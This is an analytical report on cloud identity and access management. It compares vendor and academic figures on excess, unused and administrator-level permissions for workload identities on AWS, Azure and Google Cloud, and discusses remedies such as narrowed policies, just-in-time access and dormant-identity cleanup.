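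Tenable's finding that 53% of organisations let external accounts assume critical excess permissions fits this reading less well. On AWS, an external account would do this through a role. If Tenable counts such roles as non-human identities, at least 53% of organisations must have a non-human identity with critical excess permissions, which is one point above the reported 52%. Tenable may have put these roles in a separate category or used slightly different samples for the two findings. The evidence that the 52% refers to organisations is still much stronger, and the safest statement is that 52% of organisations have at least one non-human identity with critical excess permissions.

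This also undermines Tenable's claim that non-human identities are a higher risk than human ones. Organisations usually have far more machine identities, so there are more chances for at least one to be badly over-permissioned. Sonrai's enterprises had about four machines for every person. At that ratio, and again assuming independence, Tenable's 52% and 37% would imply that a given human identity is nearly three times more likely than a given machine to hold critical excess permissions. This is only an illustration, but it shows that comparing shares of organisations can give the opposite result from comparing identities.

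### Why excess permissions are so common

Developers usually write a policy before anyone knows exactly what the program will need. If they grant too little, the program fails and someone has to fix it, while granting too much has no visible effect. A wildcard is an easy way to avoid these failures. Unit 42 counts an average of 50 actions per cloud service, and more than 500 for the largest services. If a program needs two actions from an average service, a wildcard for that service gives it 48 excess permissions.

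Policies written by the cloud provider have a similar effect because they have to suit many customers. According to Unit 42, such a policy may grant a hundred permissions to a user who needs ten. In its data, these policies granted 2.5 times as many permissions as customer-written ones. The average difference in Unit 42's *IAM Your Defense Against Cloud Threats* was larger on AWS than on Azure.

| Type of policy | Average number of permissions granted |
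|---|---|
| AWS, managed by AWS | 2,320 |
| AWS, written by the customer as a separate policy | 491 |
| AWS, written by the customer inside a single identity | 634 |
| Azure, built-in role | 2,318 |
| Azure, custom role | 1,317 |

Provider-managed policies made up 43% of the policies in use on AWS and 87% on Azure. One of the five most used on AWS was ReadOnlyAccess, which lets an identity read from a long list of services even if it needs only one.

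But managed policies can't be the whole explanation. No type of policy in Unit 42's data, including those that customers wrote themselves, had a usage rate above 3.8%. Customers who write their own policies grant fewer permissions, but still many times more than their identities use.

Copying roles spreads excess permissions further. Sonrai Security describes developers who base new roles on existing templates because this is faster than writing a narrow policy. If a template has 500 excess permissions and developers copy it for 40 deployment pipelines, the organisation acquires 20,000 excess permissions. Third-party software can add more. Dark Reading's *Cloud Apps Still Demand Way More Privileges Than They Use* (2023) describes services that request every permission they might ever use. The customer then has to accept the request or work out which permissions to refuse.

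Once the program works, nobody has much reason to narrow its policy. Brendan Hannigan, Sonrai's chief executive, told Security Boulevard that developers often receive broad privileges for a specific task and that no one later revokes them. Sonrai adds that the people who knew why a role needed its access have often left, and that the policy and the records of its use are kept in different places. Acquisitions make this worse because the buyer inherits roles that another team created under other rules.

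Most of these explanations come from vendors' experience with customers. Unit 42's comparison of policy types supports one of them with data, but it does not measure how much of the total excess each cause produces.

The vendors also disagree about how hard the problem is to fix. Unit 42 writes that organisations can reduce permissions to the right size at "zero cost". Sonrai Security writes that finding unused access takes seconds but removing it safely takes months. Sonrai has a reason to emphasise the difficulty, because it sells a product meant to speed up the removal. Its account is still more convincing, because editing the policy takes less work than finding out whether a program that hasn't used a permission for 60 or 90 days will need it next quarter.

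## Unused permissions and unneeded permissions

Published reports measure which permissions identities use and infer from this which ones they need. A log can show which permissions a program has used, but the program may still need the others later.

### Granted, used and needed

An identity has three overlapping sets of permissions: those granted to it, those it used during the observation window, and those it needs for its work. Unused permissions are granted but not used, while excess permissions are granted but not needed. If a permission is needed but not granted, the program fails when it tries to use it.

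Suppose a billing role holds 50 permissions. Over 90 days it used 10, one of which it didn't need, and its year-end run will need another 6. It has 40 unused permissions but only 35 excess ones:

40 unused − 6 needed later + 1 used without need = 35

A permission can be used without being needed. According to Google Cloud's *Overview of role recommendations*, someone who edits a virtual machine in the web console also uses the permission to read its settings, because the console displays them. A program that checks which permissions it holds on Google Cloud counts as having used every permission it checks.

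Needed permissions that look unused are the more serious problem, because removing them breaks something. They can look unused for quite different reasons:

- A billing job runs once a year, on 31 December. An analyst who searches 90 days of logs in July finds no trace of it.
- A disaster-recovery role can restore databases from backups and start replacement machines in another region. If nothing has gone wrong, nobody has used it.
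- The thumbnail function's reads never appear in the default AWS log.

A longer window solves the billing problem, but it helps little with the recovery role and not at all with the thumbnail function, which needs better logging. The table shows the chance that a window ending on a random day contains at least one run of a job.

| How often the job runs | 60 days | 90 days | 180 days | 400 days |
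|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every quarter | 66% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Every year | 16% | 25% | 49% | 100% |
| At random, once in ten years on average | 2% | 2% | 5% | 10% |

If a company rehearses its recovery twice a year, about half of all 90-day windows would show the recovery role using its permissions. When a window shows no use, someone has to know what the role is for to judge whether it needs those permissions.

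Some evidence on how much a short log window misses comes from human users rather than workloads. Sanders and Yue (2019), in *Mining Least Privilege Attribute Based Access Control Policies*, studied 16 months of AWS logs from a software company with 38 users. Active users performed an average of 66 different actions in the first month and 63 in the last, but 168 over the whole period. The groups of active users differed, so the comparison is rough, but one month of logs clearly missed many actions that users performed at other times.

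Sanders and Yue left software out of their study because its events were "very consistent", and wrote that accurate policies for it are easy to derive from logs. That is plausible for a program that does the same work every night. However, they give no figures for software, and consistent behaviour in normal months is weak evidence of which permissions a recovery role needs.

### Measuring need from source code

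Researchers can use source code to measure which permissions a program needs without waiting for it to run. If the code contains a call that deletes a file, the program may need permission to delete files, even if it has never done so. *Overprivilege Analysis of Security Policies in Serverless Cloud Applications* (Yeboah-Duako and Datta, 2026) applies this approach to 789 AWS Lambda applications with 1,293 functions.

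The applications came from public GitHub repositories with at least 10 stars. All used the Serverless Framework, a deployment tool that lets developers write a policy in the file that lists the functions. This made it possible to compare policy and code without access to a cloud account. Of 2,244 AWS applications in the supported programming languages, 886 had a function with such a policy, and the analysis failed on 97 of those.

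The researchers' tool, PrivLess, works in several steps:

1. It builds a table that maps each call in AWS's programming libraries to the permissions the call requires. Most entries are simple, so `s3.getObject` requires `s3:GetObject`. Some depend on the details of the call. For example, a request for a particular version of a file requires `s3:GetObjectVersion` instead.
2. It reads the configuration file to find the functions and their policies, and expands each wildcard into the actions it covers.
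3. Starting from each function's entry point, it follows the code through helper modules and collects every call to an AWS service.
4. It looks up these calls in the table, which gives a first list of required permissions.
5. It corrects this list against the developer's policy. PrivLess assumes that the policy works, so it drops any permission the policy doesn't grant. It also puts back some granted permissions that it may have missed, such as further read permissions for a service the function already reads from.
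6. It subtracts the corrected list from the grant. The remainder is the excess.

One case study is a small application with five functions that create, list, fetch, update and delete records in a DynamoDB table. A single policy gives every function the same six permissions. Each function needs only one, a different one in each case, and none needs `dynamodb:Query`. For the application as a whole, one of the six permissions is excess, or 17%. Counted separately for each function, 25 of the 30 grants are excess, or 83%, which is the figure the study reports.

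The correction in step 5 matters because the line between needed and unneeded permissions depends partly on a rule of thumb, even when the code is available. PrivLess counted `dynamodb:Query` as excess in this application. The code in another case study didn't call it either, but PrivLess put it back because the functions used other DynamoDB actions.

### What the PrivLess averages cover

Yeboah-Duako and Datta found that 376 of the 789 applications, or 47.7%, had excess permissions. Their figures for the size of the excess are harder to interpret because the paper gives two sets of means.

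| Figure | Permissions granted | Permissions required | Granted per required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean in the introduction | 418.75 | 1.55 | 270 |
| Mean in the results section | 683.37 | 2.40 | 285 |
| Median in the results section | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| Total for all applications | 538,390 | 1,896 | 284 |

The paper doesn't reconcile the two means. Dividing the totals by 789 applications gives 682 and 2.40, which almost match the figures in the results section. Dividing them by 1,293 functions gives 416 and 1.47, which are close to those in the introduction. The introduction may therefore give averages per function, perhaps from an earlier run of the analysis, although it refers to applications.

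The mean mostly reflects the 184 applications with wildcards in their actions, which hold 98% of all the permissions granted. Ten of them use a bare `*`, and if each of these holds all of the roughly 20,000 actions that AWS now offers, the ten account for over a third of the total. The other 605 applications hold an average of about 15 permissions each.

The headline reduction of 99.65% pools all these permissions, so it mostly reflects the wildcards. The paper also gives average reductions of 98.69% for applications with wildcards and 61.78% for those without. These averages appear to leave out applications with no excess, because only 59.2% of the applications with wildcards had any, and an average over all of them couldn't be higher than 59.2%.

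On that reading, applications with excess permissions could lose an average of 72% of their permissions. If applications without excess are counted as zero, the average over all 789 falls to about 35%. The same data therefore support both "99.65% of permissions are unneeded" and "the average application needs about 65% of its permissions". The figures again differ because the first pools permissions across all applications, while the second averages each application's ratio.

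According to the introduction, policies shared by all of an application's functions granted 95.94 times as many permissions as required, compared with 3.60 times for function-specific policies. In the results section, the reductions are 73.97% and 41.35%, which correspond to only 3.8 and 1.7 times. Averaging could explain much of this difference, because a few extreme ratios can raise an average without limit, while no reduction can exceed 100%. Function-specific policies were less excessive in both comparisons, but only 52 applications used them exclusively, and their developers may have been more careful.

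Some of the case studies also exaggerate the excess because they count each granted permission once per function but each required permission only once. A photo application has 18 functions that share a policy of 29 permissions, which makes 522 grants. PrivLess would keep 22 of the 29 for every function. The study compares 522 with 22 and reports a 95.8% reduction, but the policy would shrink by only 24%, from 29 permissions to 22. If the study's totals use the same method, they exaggerate the excess too, though probably less, since the average application has only 1.6 functions.

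The thumbnail role's ratio of 1.9% is based on the 106 actions that the study's background section gives for `s3:*`, but one of its case studies expands the same wildcard to 229. With 229, the role would use 0.9% of its S3 permissions.

### Why 48% and 99% can both be right

More than half of the applications had no excess permissions by this method, while Unit 42 found unused permissions on 99% of cloud identities. Part of the difference arises because this method measures need, whereas Unit 42 measured use. If code uses a permission only in a year-end run, the permission counts as needed in July, but a 60-day log ending that month doesn't show its use.

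The size of the policies probably matters more. The median application in the PrivLess study has 9 permissions, while the average customer-written AWS policy in Unit 42's data grants 491. If each permission independently had a 99% chance of being needed, a policy with 9 permissions would include an unneeded one about 9% of the time, and a policy with 491 almost always would.

The 47.7% figure is also probably too low. The paper counts 75 of the 184 applications with wildcards as having no excess permissions, without explanation. Few programs could need every action a wildcard allows. If all 184 had excess permissions, the share would rise to 57%. The study also checks for excess across each application as a whole, so a policy shared by several functions counts as having no excess if each permission is needed by at least one of them.

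PrivLess can also miss calls. In the photo application, for example, it can't follow how a framework passes AWS connections between parts of the program. Public repositories also contain starter projects and examples, whose policies may be tidier or less tidy than those in a large company's cloud. The study is good evidence that some small, explicit policies have no excess permissions, but it can't be used to estimate what share of identities in a typical enterprise have excess permissions.

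### Removing permissions until something breaks

A more direct test of need is to remove permissions one at a time and see whether the program still works. Filieri, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *IAM Policy Autopilot*, did this at AWS for ten small applications, each written in four programming languages. They produced a minimal policy for each application by removing actions from a working policy until any further removal made the application fail.

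For each minimal policy, the combination of AWS-managed policies that covered it with the fewest actions still granted an average of 51 times as many actions as the application needed. A developer choosing policies by hand would probably grant more.

Filieri and colleagues also tested their own tool, which generates policies from source code much as PrivLess does. Its policies contained 2.2 to 4.4 times as many actions as the minimal ones, depending on the programming language. But they lacked a permission that one of the ten applications needed, because AWS's Redshift database service makes a further request on the caller's behalf. Similarly, when a program saves a file to an encrypted bucket, S3 may request an encryption key from AWS's key service. The program's role needs permission for that request even though its code never calls the key service. This need can depend on a setting of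 the bucket, which may not appear in the source code.

Gill, Dietl and Tripunitara's *Least Privilege Calls to Amazon Web Services* (2023) describes AWS's documentation as inadequate for finding the permissions a call needs. The paper identifies the required permissions for 707 methods in five services.

For a larger test, Filieri and colleagues used an open-source chatbot running on AWS and replaced the policies of 12 of its components with ones the tool generated. The developers' policies contained 937 actions in total, and the generated policies contained 586. Eleven components worked with the generated policies. The twelfth failed in 12 of 16 scenarios because it read its settings through a helper library that the tool didn't recognise.

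The results of a removal test depend on which code the tester runs. If nobody runs the year-end branch of the billing program, the test will remove the permissions that branch needs, just as a 90-day log analysis would.

### How AWS and Google suggest removals

Cloud providers have access to the logs but usually not to their customers' source code, so their tools infer which permissions an identity needs from the ones it uses. Since late 2023, AWS's IAM Access Analyzer has listed the permissions that an identity has not used over a given period. *Automatically Reducing Privilege for Access Control Policies* (D'Antoni, Ding and colleagues, 2024), an AWS research paper, used the tool's findings over 180 days for six roles. Blocking the unused actions reduced the number of allowed actions by 57% on average, with a range from 18% to 98%.

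At the time, the findings listed unused actions but not unused resources. A role that was allowed to read every bucket but read only one would therefore produce no finding for its read permission.

Turning findings into a policy can also go wrong. The researchers' program first tried to summarise the unused actions with a single pattern. When the actions came from different services, the only pattern that covered them all was `*`, so the proposed policy denied everything. This happened for every role in the test. The researchers fixed it by having the program list the actions separately.

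Google Cloud's IAM recommender compares the permissions an identity holds with those it used in the last 90 days, the longest window available. By default, it waits for 90 days of data before making a recommendation. Customers can shorten this wait to 30 or 60 days for roles granted on a project, but Google Cloud warns that this might reduce accuracy.

Google also tries to predict which unused permissions an identity will need. Its machine-learning model identifies permissions that other identities often use together. If many identities that use permissions A and B also use C, Google may suggest keeping C for an identity that has used only A and B. The predictions are also based on which permissions appear together in Google's predefined roles and how similar the permissions' names are.

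This could preserve a permission that the billing role needs at year end, if the role does similar work during the rest of the year. It is less likely to help a recovery role that has not been used, because the model has no recent activity to work from. The recommender may then suggest revoking the role. It doesn't apply its recommendations automatically, so an administrator who knows the role's purpose can dismiss the suggestion.

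Following the advice of Google's recommender doesn't necessarily remove all unused permissions. It often suggests a narrower predefined role, which can still contain many permissions the identity has never used. A custom role matches what the identity uses more closely, but the customer has to maintain it. The recommender also skips some grants, including all conditional ones.

### Granting too much or too little

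*Minimizing Privilege Assignment Errors in Cloud Services* (Sanders and Yue, 2018) describes security policies as always imperfect. Granting too much creates a security risk, and granting too little creates work for whoever has to correct the policy. Counting only unused permissions misses the second problem, since an empty policy would have none even though the program couldn't do anything.

In their 2019 study, Sanders and Yue generated a policy from one period of logs and tested it against the next period. They counted it as an error if the policy denied a permission that a user then tried to use, or granted one that nobody used. Defining "needed" as used in the next period makes it testable, but still leaves out rare events.

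The simplest method is to grant exactly what each user did during the observation window. A longer window denies fewer permissions that users need later, but grants more that they don't use. Sanders and Yue's method looks for patterns, such as which kinds of user perform which actions on which resources. With 30 days of logs, it correctly granted more permissions than the simple method did with 120 days. Administrators can also set how much weight it gives to each type of error.

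D'Antoni and colleagues address the same problem with a program that narrows existing policies, replacing broad patterns with narrower ones that still cover every logged request. For example, if a role may perform every S3 action that begins with Get but has only fetched files from one folder, the program limits it to `s3:GetObject` on that folder. The narrowed policy would still allow the role to fetch new files in the folder, which a policy listing only the logged requests would deny.

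In a test on 11 roles from AWS employees' accounts, using three months of logs from 2023, the program removed an average of 76% of each role's actions. Across all the roles combined, the number of actions fell from 1,278 to 67, a reduction of 95%. This is close to the vendors' usage figures, although 11 volunteered roles are a very small sample.

The researchers tested whether the narrower policies would refuse legitimate requests by generating them from the first part of each log and checking them against the whole log. Policies based on the first 5% of requests allowed every request for six of the 11 roles, and policies based on the first 50% did so for all 11. For one role, a policy based on the first 10% of requests allowed only 62% of the total, because the early log reflected setup work rather than what the role did later.

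This supports the idea that software behaves predictably, at least over a few weeks. But both parts of each log came from the same three months, so the test couldn't detect a permission that a role needs only once a year.

Kazdagli, Tiwari and Kumar (2022), in *Using Constraint Programming and Graph Representation Learning*, developed a program that groups users with similar work and gives each group access to the data it uses. The program can tolerate a small share of unused access per user, and they suggest 15% as an example. They argue that this makes policies easier to understand and is unlikely to affect security much. An identity that uses 90% of its permissions would be within the 15% limit but would fail Unit 42's test.

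The distinction between unused and unneeded permissions makes little difference to the size of the gap. Suppose an identity has 2,000 permissions and used 40 of them in 90 days, but needs 120 over a year. Then 94% of its permissions are unneeded, compared with the 98% that were unused in those 90 days. The distinction matters much more when someone removes permissions. If 100 unused permissions each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being needed next year, independently of the others, removing them all carries about a 10% chance of breaking something.

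### How often people ask for permissions back

If vendors removed many permissions that identities needed, their customers would have to keep restoring them. Sonrai Security, whose product blocks unused sensitive permissions, reports that this is rare. It says enterprises using its approach receive an average of six access requests per 90 days.

Sonrai credits the figure to its Cloud Access Risk Report but doesn't state how many enterprises it covers or how many permissions they had blocked. From its wording, the figure seems to be an average of six requests per enterprise per quarter. If these enterprises resemble the 25 in Sonrai's earlier sample, which averaged 11,290 identities each, that would be one request per quarter for every 1,900 identities. If the six requests were an average per cloud account, each enterprise would receive about 2,400 per quarter, since those in the sample had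 around 400 accounts each.

On the more natural reading, six is very low and supports the view that most unused sensitive permissions are also unneeded. But the figure counts only requests, so it misses cases where a blocked job fails unnoticed or an engineer gives the work to another role. An average over 90 days could also hide a concentration of requests at year end. And the figure covers only sensitive permissions, so it doesn't show what would happen if a company removed every unused permission.

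For jobs that run only occasionally, Sonrai has the first run trigger a request, which takes minutes to approve. This may be fine for the billing job if someone is available on 31 December and the job can wait or start again. It is riskier for the recovery role, because the approvers and the chat application they use may be unavailable in the same outage. A company could exempt the role from removal and rehearse its use, but most 90-day reports would still show the role as unused.

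## Standing administrator rights

Every count so far gives each permission equal weight, but one permission can give more access than all the others combined. Suppose the thumbnail function's role holds its two S3 permissions and `iam:PutRolePolicy`, which lets it write policies for roles. The function uses two of its three permissions, or 67%, far above any vendor's average. But someone who took over the function could use the third to add a policy to its own role that allows everything.

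### Two kinds of administrator

An identity can be an administrator because someone granted it every permission. On AWS, this usually means the managed policy AdministratorAccess or a custom policy that allows `*` on all resources. Each AWS account also has a root user, which has unlimited rights and can delete the account. Datadog's *State of AWS Security* (2022) found that about 10% of more than 600 organisations had an active access key for a root user, which a program could use as easily as a person. The organisations were customers of Datadog, which sells cloud monitoring and security software.

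An identity with few permissions can also be an administrator if those permissions let it obtain the rest, which is known as *privilege escalation*. It might rewrite its own policy, or create a new user with full rights and act as that user. It might also start a virtual machine and use `iam:PassRole` to give the machine a more powerful role, if the account has one that virtual machines can assume.

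A search for roles and policies with "administrator" in their names misses most identities of this kind. *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study* (Tafani-Dereeper, 2025) gives the example of AWSMarketplaceFullAccess. The name suggests a policy for buying software, but an identity that holds it can take control of the account by starting a machine with a privileged role. In 2023, Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* listed 31 AWS-managed policies that it considered sufficient for privilege escalation. Only two have "Administrator" in their names, and the others include DataScientist and AWSBatchServiceRole.

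To find these identities, an analyst has to expand each policy into its actions and look for combinations known to allow escalation. Usage records are little help, because an identity can hold such a combination for years without using it, and AWS's last-accessed record omits `iam:PassRole`. Yeboah-Duako and Datta found that developers had granted these permissions without needing them in 18.8% of the serverless applications they studied.

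### Microsoft's super identities

Microsoft uses the term *super identity* for a human or workload identity with access to all permissions and all resources. According to Microsoft, super identities made up more than 50% of all identities in both 2022 and 2023. Workloads rose from six in ten super identities to seven in ten.

The size of that rise is uncertain. Microsoft's 2023 report put workloads at "over 40%" of super identities, a phrase unlikely to mean 60%. The later report may have reversed the earlier ratio. If so, the workload share rose much more, from about 40% to about 70%.

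In the 2023 report, super identities made up more than 45% of identities on Azure and more than 70% on Google Cloud. The report gives no figure for AWS.

Microsoft's own totals make the claim that half of all identities are super identities hard to accept as stated. Half of the 209 million identities it found in 2023 is 104.5 million. If three in ten of those were human, about 31 million of the 34.5 million human identities Microsoft found, or 91%, would have had access to everything. The same calculation gives 42% for workload identities.

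The figures for 2022 cannot all describe the same population. With ten workload identities for every human one, humans made up 9% of identities. But if half of all identities were super identities and four in ten of those were human, human super identities made up 20% of all identities. Microsoft probably averaged some of these figures over organisations and others over identities.

The scope of "everything" is also unclear. Microsoft's 2024 definition refers to a customer's entire cloud estate. On a literal reading, a customer of all three big clouds would have a super identity only if one identity had full rights in all of them, which must be rare. But the same report warns about any single AWS account, Azure subscription or Google Cloud project "with multiple super identities", which suggests that full rights in one of these are enough. The enterprises in Sonrai's sample had about 400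 accounts each, so an administrator of one account would control about 0.25% of an enterprise's accounts.

On Google Cloud, a default setting may explain much of the 70%. At the time of the 2023 report, Google gave the default service account for virtual machines the Editor role unless the customer turned this setting off. Editors can change or delete most resources in a project. Microsoft found service accounts with overly broad Owner or Editor roles in more than 60% of projects. Unlike editors, owners can also decide who else has access, and Microsoft doesn't state whether it counts editors as super identities.

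### Datadog's counts of virtual machines

Datadog counts virtual machines by the permissions of the identity they run under. These permissions matter because an attacker who breaks into a web application on a machine can often steal the machine's temporary credentials and use them elsewhere. The table combines results from the 2023 and 2024 editions of Datadog's *State of Cloud Security*, each based on thousands of organisations.

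| Virtual machines | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AWS: full administrator | 1.5% | Under 1% |
| AWS: can become administrator by escalation | 7.2% | 2.8% |
| AWS: can connect to other machines in the account | 5.4% | 4.3% |
| AWS: broad access to data, such as every S3 bucket | 20% | 17.6% |
| AWS: at least one of these | 23% | Over 18% |
| Google Cloud: editor of the project | 20% | 13% |
| Google Cloud: can read all stored files in the project | 17% | 20% |
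| Google Cloud: either of these | 37% | 33% |

In 2023, Datadog's definition of escalation included machines that already had full administrator rights. Excluding those, about 5.7% of machines could become administrators. A search for full administrators would have missed this group, which made up about four in five of the machines that could take over their account.

These counts can be too high or too low. In 2023, Datadog ignored permissions boundaries and organisation-wide limits, so it may have included machines whose escalation rights were blocked by those limits. It also counted escalation permissions only if they applied to all resources, so it would have missed a role that could rewrite only its own policy, which is enough to gain full control.

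The fall from 7.2% to 2.8% may partly reflect changes in what Datadog measured. In 2023, Datadog published the list of permissions it treated as escalation. It did not publish one in 2024, so the definition may have changed. The sample also grew from customers of Datadog's cloud security product in 2023 to include customers of its monitoring and logging products in 2024. Datadog thought the security customers' clouds were probably in better shape than most. If that is right, adding the other customers should have raised the share, which makes some real improvement more likely.

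Datadog Security Labs (2025) reported that 23% of virtual machines on Google Cloud were overprivileged in 2025. If the definition stayed the same, this continues the decline from 37% to 33%. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) does not count privileged machines, but it reports that 14% of organisations run machines in their AWS management account, up from 9% in 2025. The management account controls an organisation's other AWS accounts, so an attacker who compromises one machine there may be able to take over all of them.

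Counting machines can understate how many programs have access to powerful credentials. Many organisations run software in containers on Kubernetes, which spreads them across a group of machines called a cluster. By default, a program in any container can obtain the credentials of the machine it runs on, and dozens of applications may share that machine. In 2024, Datadog found that 10% of AWS's managed clusters had machines with at least one of the four kinds of risky access in the table.

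Counting roles would give yet another result, because several machines can share one role. According to the cloud security company Orca Security, 12% of organisations have a single permissive role shared by more than 50 machines. If an organisation has 100 roles and 150 machines, and its one administrator role is attached to 50 machines, 1% of its roles but 33% of its machines have administrator rights.

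### Why the two counts are so far apart

Microsoft's figure of more than 50% is over 30 times Datadog's 1.5% for AWS machines in 2023, but it combines AWS, Azure and Google Cloud, and Microsoft published separate figures only for Azure and Google Cloud. Google Cloud allows a fairer comparison, between Microsoft's 70% of identities and Datadog's 20% of virtual machines with the Editor role. Datadog left out Azure machines because too few customers shared the necessary data, so it has no figure to compare with Microsoft's 45% for Azure.

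The two companies also counted different things. Datadog looked only at virtual machines, while Microsoft included people, idle identities and deployment pipelines. Datadog notes that pipelines usually have broad rights to deploy software, so leaving them out lowers the share of administrators. If 100 machines use the same default service account, Datadog counts 100 privileged machines, while Microsoft presumably counts one super identity.

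One pair of results suggests that the customers themselves were not very different. In its 2023 report, Microsoft found that more than 70% of AWS accounts had at least one virtual machine with access to every S3 bucket. In Datadog's data for that year, 20% of AWS machines had broad access to data. If each machine independently had a 20% chance of such access, an account with six machines would have at least one 74% of the time:

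1 − 0.8⁶ = 74%

Datadog's category also includes access to databases and stored passwords, so the match is only approximate. It still suggests that the companies' figures differ mostly because they counted different things, rather than because Microsoft's customers are unusually careless.

The claim that half of all cloud identities can do everything is therefore poorly supported. More plausibly, about half of the identities in Microsoft's sample had very broad rights in at least one account, subscription or project. For virtual machines on AWS, the better estimate is that at most 1.5% were full administrators and that 3% to 7% either were administrators or could have become administrators.

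### Roles for outside companies

Many organisations give outside companies access to their clouds, for example to monitor machines or collect logs. On AWS, the customer usually creates a role whose trust policy allows the outside company's account to assume it. The outside company can then use the role at any time, and so can an attacker who breaks into that company's account.

Tenable found that 53% of organisations let external accounts assume roles with critical excess permissions, and that 14% expose more than 75% of their cloud resources this way. Tenable's summary doesn't specify whether the outsiders can read, change or merely list the exposed resources. A backup service may have a good reason to reach most of a customer's resources, so wide reach alone doesn't prove that the access is excessive.

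Datadog's 2024 data make Tenable's 53% more believable. Among roles for known software vendors, Datadog found that 10% let the vendor take over the account or read all its data. Organisations had an average of 10.2 such vendor roles, but a median of 3. If each role independently had a 10% chance of being this broad, the chance of having at least one would be 27% for an organisation with three roles and 65% for one with ten. Tenable's figure, which also covers contractors and partners, lies between these.

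Datadog also found that 2% of vendor roles did not require an external ID, a value that identifies the customer on whose behalf the vendor is acting. Without this check, an attacker might trick the vendor's software into using another customer's role. This *confused deputy* attack doesn't require breaking into either company.

### Standing and just-in-time access

The alternative to standing access is *just-in-time access*, in which an identity holds its permissions only during a task. The program or a person requests the permissions and gives a reason. An approver or an automatic rule checks the request, and a separate system then grants the permissions for a fixed period and withdraws them afterwards.

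Suppose a pipeline deploys software five times a day and takes ten minutes each time. Standing access gives it deployment rights all day, while just-in-time access gives it those rights for only 50 minutes, or 3.5% of the day. With just-in-time access, someone who stole the pipeline's credentials at a random moment usually couldn't deploy anything.

Just-in-time access shortens the time an identity holds administrator rights but doesn't reduce those rights, so it helps less against an attacker who can choose when to act. Malicious code hidden in a software library runs during the deployment, when the pipeline has its full rights. An attacker who controls the pipeline might also be able to request access in its name.

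Temporary credentials alone don't provide just-in-time access, because a program can fetch new ones at any time. The entitlement must also be temporary or depend on something the program can't control, such as a colleague's approval of the change.

Both vendors recommend just-in-time access. Microsoft advises customers to grant high-risk permissions only on demand, through an approval process. Tenable sells a product that activates overprivileged roles only when needed. Neither reports how many workload identities could use just-in-time access, or how often a refused or delayed request stopped a program.

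An approval process suits people better than software that runs unattended. An engineer who needs to repair a database can explain why and wait five minutes. The thumbnail function may receive a picture at any moment and thousands in a day, so nobody could approve each one. An automatic rule could, but if it grants access every time a picture arrives, the function effectively has standing access, so a narrow policy is the better remedy.

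Older programs are a further problem because most are written to have their permissions when they start. Developers would have to rewrite them to request access, wait for it and recover if the request fails. Microsoft notes that some workload identities are embedded in a program's code, which makes them hard to change without side effects.

The system that grants access also needs standing permissions. If it can give any role administrator rights, it can escalate to administrator itself, and an attacker who controls it can approve their own requests. A customer can reduce this risk by limiting which permissions the system may grant and to which roles.

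Just-in-time access works best for unattended software when the extra permissions are needed rarely and at a known time. The billing role from the earlier example holds 50 permissions but needs only 9 for most of the year and another 6 for its year-end run. It could keep the 9 as standing access, and a scheduler could add the 6 on 31 December and remove them the next day. The scheduler would need the right to grant only those 6 permissions, and only to that role.

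## Dormant identities that keep their privileges

Narrow policies and just-in-time access are remedies for identities that are still in use, but many cloud identities are unused. A role created for a test can keep its administrator rights for years after the test ends.

### Dormant and over-permissioned identities

A *dormant identity* is one that used none of its permissions during the observation window. Sonrai Security distinguishes it from an over-permissioned identity, which is active but holds far more permissions than it needs. If the thumbnail function runs every day with `s3:*`, its role is over-permissioned and needs a narrower policy. If the company closes the website that used the thumbnails, the role becomes dormant and no longer needs even the two permissions in the narrowest policy.

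Dormant identities lower the ratio of used to granted permissions even if every active identity has exactly the permissions it needs. Suppose a company has 100 roles with ten permissions each. If 40 roles use all ten and 60 are dormant, the company uses 400 of 1,000 permissions, or 40%. If the dormant roles hold 100 permissions each instead, the company uses 400 of 6,400, or about 6%.

Dormancy alone probably doesn't explain Microsoft's low ratios, however. In 2023, workload identities used 3% of their permissions and 40% of them were inactive. If the 3% is a plain mean, leaving out the inactive identities raises it only to 5%:

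3% / 0.6 = 5%

If the figure is a pooled ratio, the result depends on how many permissions the inactive identities held. The active identities would have used 30% of their permissions only if the inactive ones held 90% of all permissions.

### How many identities are dormant

Microsoft, Sonrai and Tenable have all published figures on dormant identities, but they counted different groups. Tenable's *Cloud and AI Security Risk Report 2026* (2026) covers only identities that have administrator rights or can obtain them.

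| Source | Identities counted | Sample | Observation window | Share dormant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2021 | Workload | Risk assessments at over 150 organisations | Not stated | Over 40% |
| Microsoft, 2023, on 2022 | Workload | Over 500 risk assessments | 90 days | Over 80% |
| Microsoft, 2024, on 2023 | Workload | 174.3 million identities in customers' clouds | 90 days | 40% |
| Sonrai Security, 2024 | Human and machine | 25 large enterprises | Not stated | 61% |
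| Tenable, 2026 | Human and non-human, with administrator rights or a way to obtain them | Public cloud and enterprise environments | 90 days | 49% |

In Sonrai's data, machines made up 81% of all identities and 88% of the dormant ones, so about 66% of machine identities were dormant, compared with 39% of human ones.

Tenable's 49% is the only figure in the table that shows what share of identities with dangerous privileges are dormant. Microsoft wrote in 2024 that a significant number of workload super identities were probably unmanaged, but it inferred this from the inactivity of workload identities in general.

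Tenable also states in a chart caption that 37% of highly overprivileged non-human identities are inactive. This number may be a mistake, possibly from misreading the chart, because the same blog post gives 37% as the figure for human identities with critical excess permissions. If the number is correct, human identities must have a dormancy rate well above 49% to produce the overall average, which is the opposite of Sonrai's pattern.

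Other companies found lower figures in different populations. Symmetry Systems (2024), a data security company, found that 24.5% of identities with access to data were dormant, meaning they had accessed no data in over 90 days. An identity that does nothing also accesses no data, so this test, applied to the same identities as Microsoft's, would find at least as many dormant ones. The lower result must therefore come from differences in the identities or the logs.

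Help Net Security's *Non-human identities push identity security into uncharted territory* reports that 38% of the users in companies' login systems had been inactive for at least 90 days, based on data from Veza, which sells access management software. Many of these accounts presumably belong to people, so the figure is a poor guide to workloads.

### Microsoft's fall from 80% to 40%

Microsoft credits the halving between 2022 and 2023 to Entra Permissions Management, which it says made inactive identities more visible to customers. It also says organisations were beginning to understand why workload identities need protection. Both may be true, but several other changes could have produced the same fall.

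The two figures may be different kinds of average. Simons (2023), in *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks report now published*, calls the 80% an "average percentage", which could mean that Microsoft calculated a share for each organisation and averaged those. Other figures in the 2023 report support this. With ten workload identities for every human one, 80% inactivity across all workload identities would make at least 73% of all identities inactive, even if every human identity was active. Microsoft reported the overall share as "over 60%", which would be an unusual way to describe 73% or more.

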